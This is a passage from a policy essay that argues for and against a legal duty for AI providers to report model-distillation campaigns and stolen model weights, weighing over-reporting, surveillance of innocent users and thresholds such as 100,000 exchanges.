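A reporting deadline would help most where one provider's discovery could protect another. If both American companies whose models Zhipu used for its split project had sent a short notice to the same agency, the agency might have connected the two notices. It could also have warned a company outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as SpaceXAI.

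A common form would also make providers' numbers comparable. It could include the dates of the activity, the number of linked accounts, the exchanges and tokens involved, the models used, and the evidence for attribution. Outsiders could then see whether Anthropic suffers more distillation than Google or only publishes more about it. CISA's existing form would need changes. The version it released in November describes attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue Anthropic used in its study of banned accounts, but its questions cover whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and a distiller with 5,000 paid accounts may have used none of these.

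Researchers who study incidents caused by AI agents have made proposals that would work here too. GovAI recommends that laws cover near misses, specify which data developers must preserve, and test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. A near miss could include a failed attempt to steal model weights, and other providers would learn nearly as much from it as from a successful theft. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says California must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

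### The case against, and what a narrow duty could look like

The most predictable problem is too many reports. If a vaguely worded duty had covered 1% of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, the company alone would have filed 114,000 reports, or about 630 a day. Banks have a similar incentive to over-report. A bank can get into serious trouble for failing to report a criminal, but an unnecessary report does it little harm, so American banks file millions of reports a year and investigators can't follow up on most of them.

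Too many reports would also mean surveillance of innocent people. Providers can't easily tell a Chinese military researcher from a Chinese student in Toronto, so a law that punished them for failing to report the researcher would push them to report the student too. They would start to see Chinese names, Chinese-language prompts and Chinese passports as reasons to file a report, and the people reported might never find out.

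A badly designed reporting duty could reduce what providers know. SB 53's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look has nothing to report. This is a much bigger problem for reseller networks, which nobody finds without an expensive search, than for catastrophes, which are hard to miss. A company could lawfully cut its investigations team, or sell more services with zero data retention, and its reporting record would look better. Congress could respond by requiring providers to search, but compulsory searches raise the Fourth Amendment problem and would make users' conversations less private. The law on child abuse material avoids this by requiring services to report what they know about but not to search for it.

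A law could avoid some of these problems by basing the duty to report on things the provider can observe and count. A duty to report "state-linked" use would depend on the provider's own judgement, and a provider that wanted to avoid filing could always stop investigating while its confidence was low. The law could instead require a report when a provider finds linked accounts that it believes have sent at least 100,000 exchanges for distillation. Every campaign for which Anthropic has published a total would have qualified, since the smallest was 150,000. A distiller could stay below the threshold by spreading its work over several providers, but it would have to collect much less from each.

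A report limited to technical indicators would be enough for most distillation cases. It would be of little use in the radar researcher's case, because his account looks ordinary apart from what he wrote. Cases like his are the hardest to cover without asking providers to read and judge their customers' work for the government, and they could reasonably be left to voluntary referral.

A new reporting duty is easiest to justify for stolen model weights. Thefts should be rare, a report need not reveal anything about ordinary customers, and the provider can't undo the loss by closing an account. The provider may also have a strong commercial reason not to disclose the theft. California requires a report only if someone is hurt, and removing that condition would close most of the gap there. Congress could do the same nationwide by requiring providers to report thefts to CISA or the FBI within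 72 hours.
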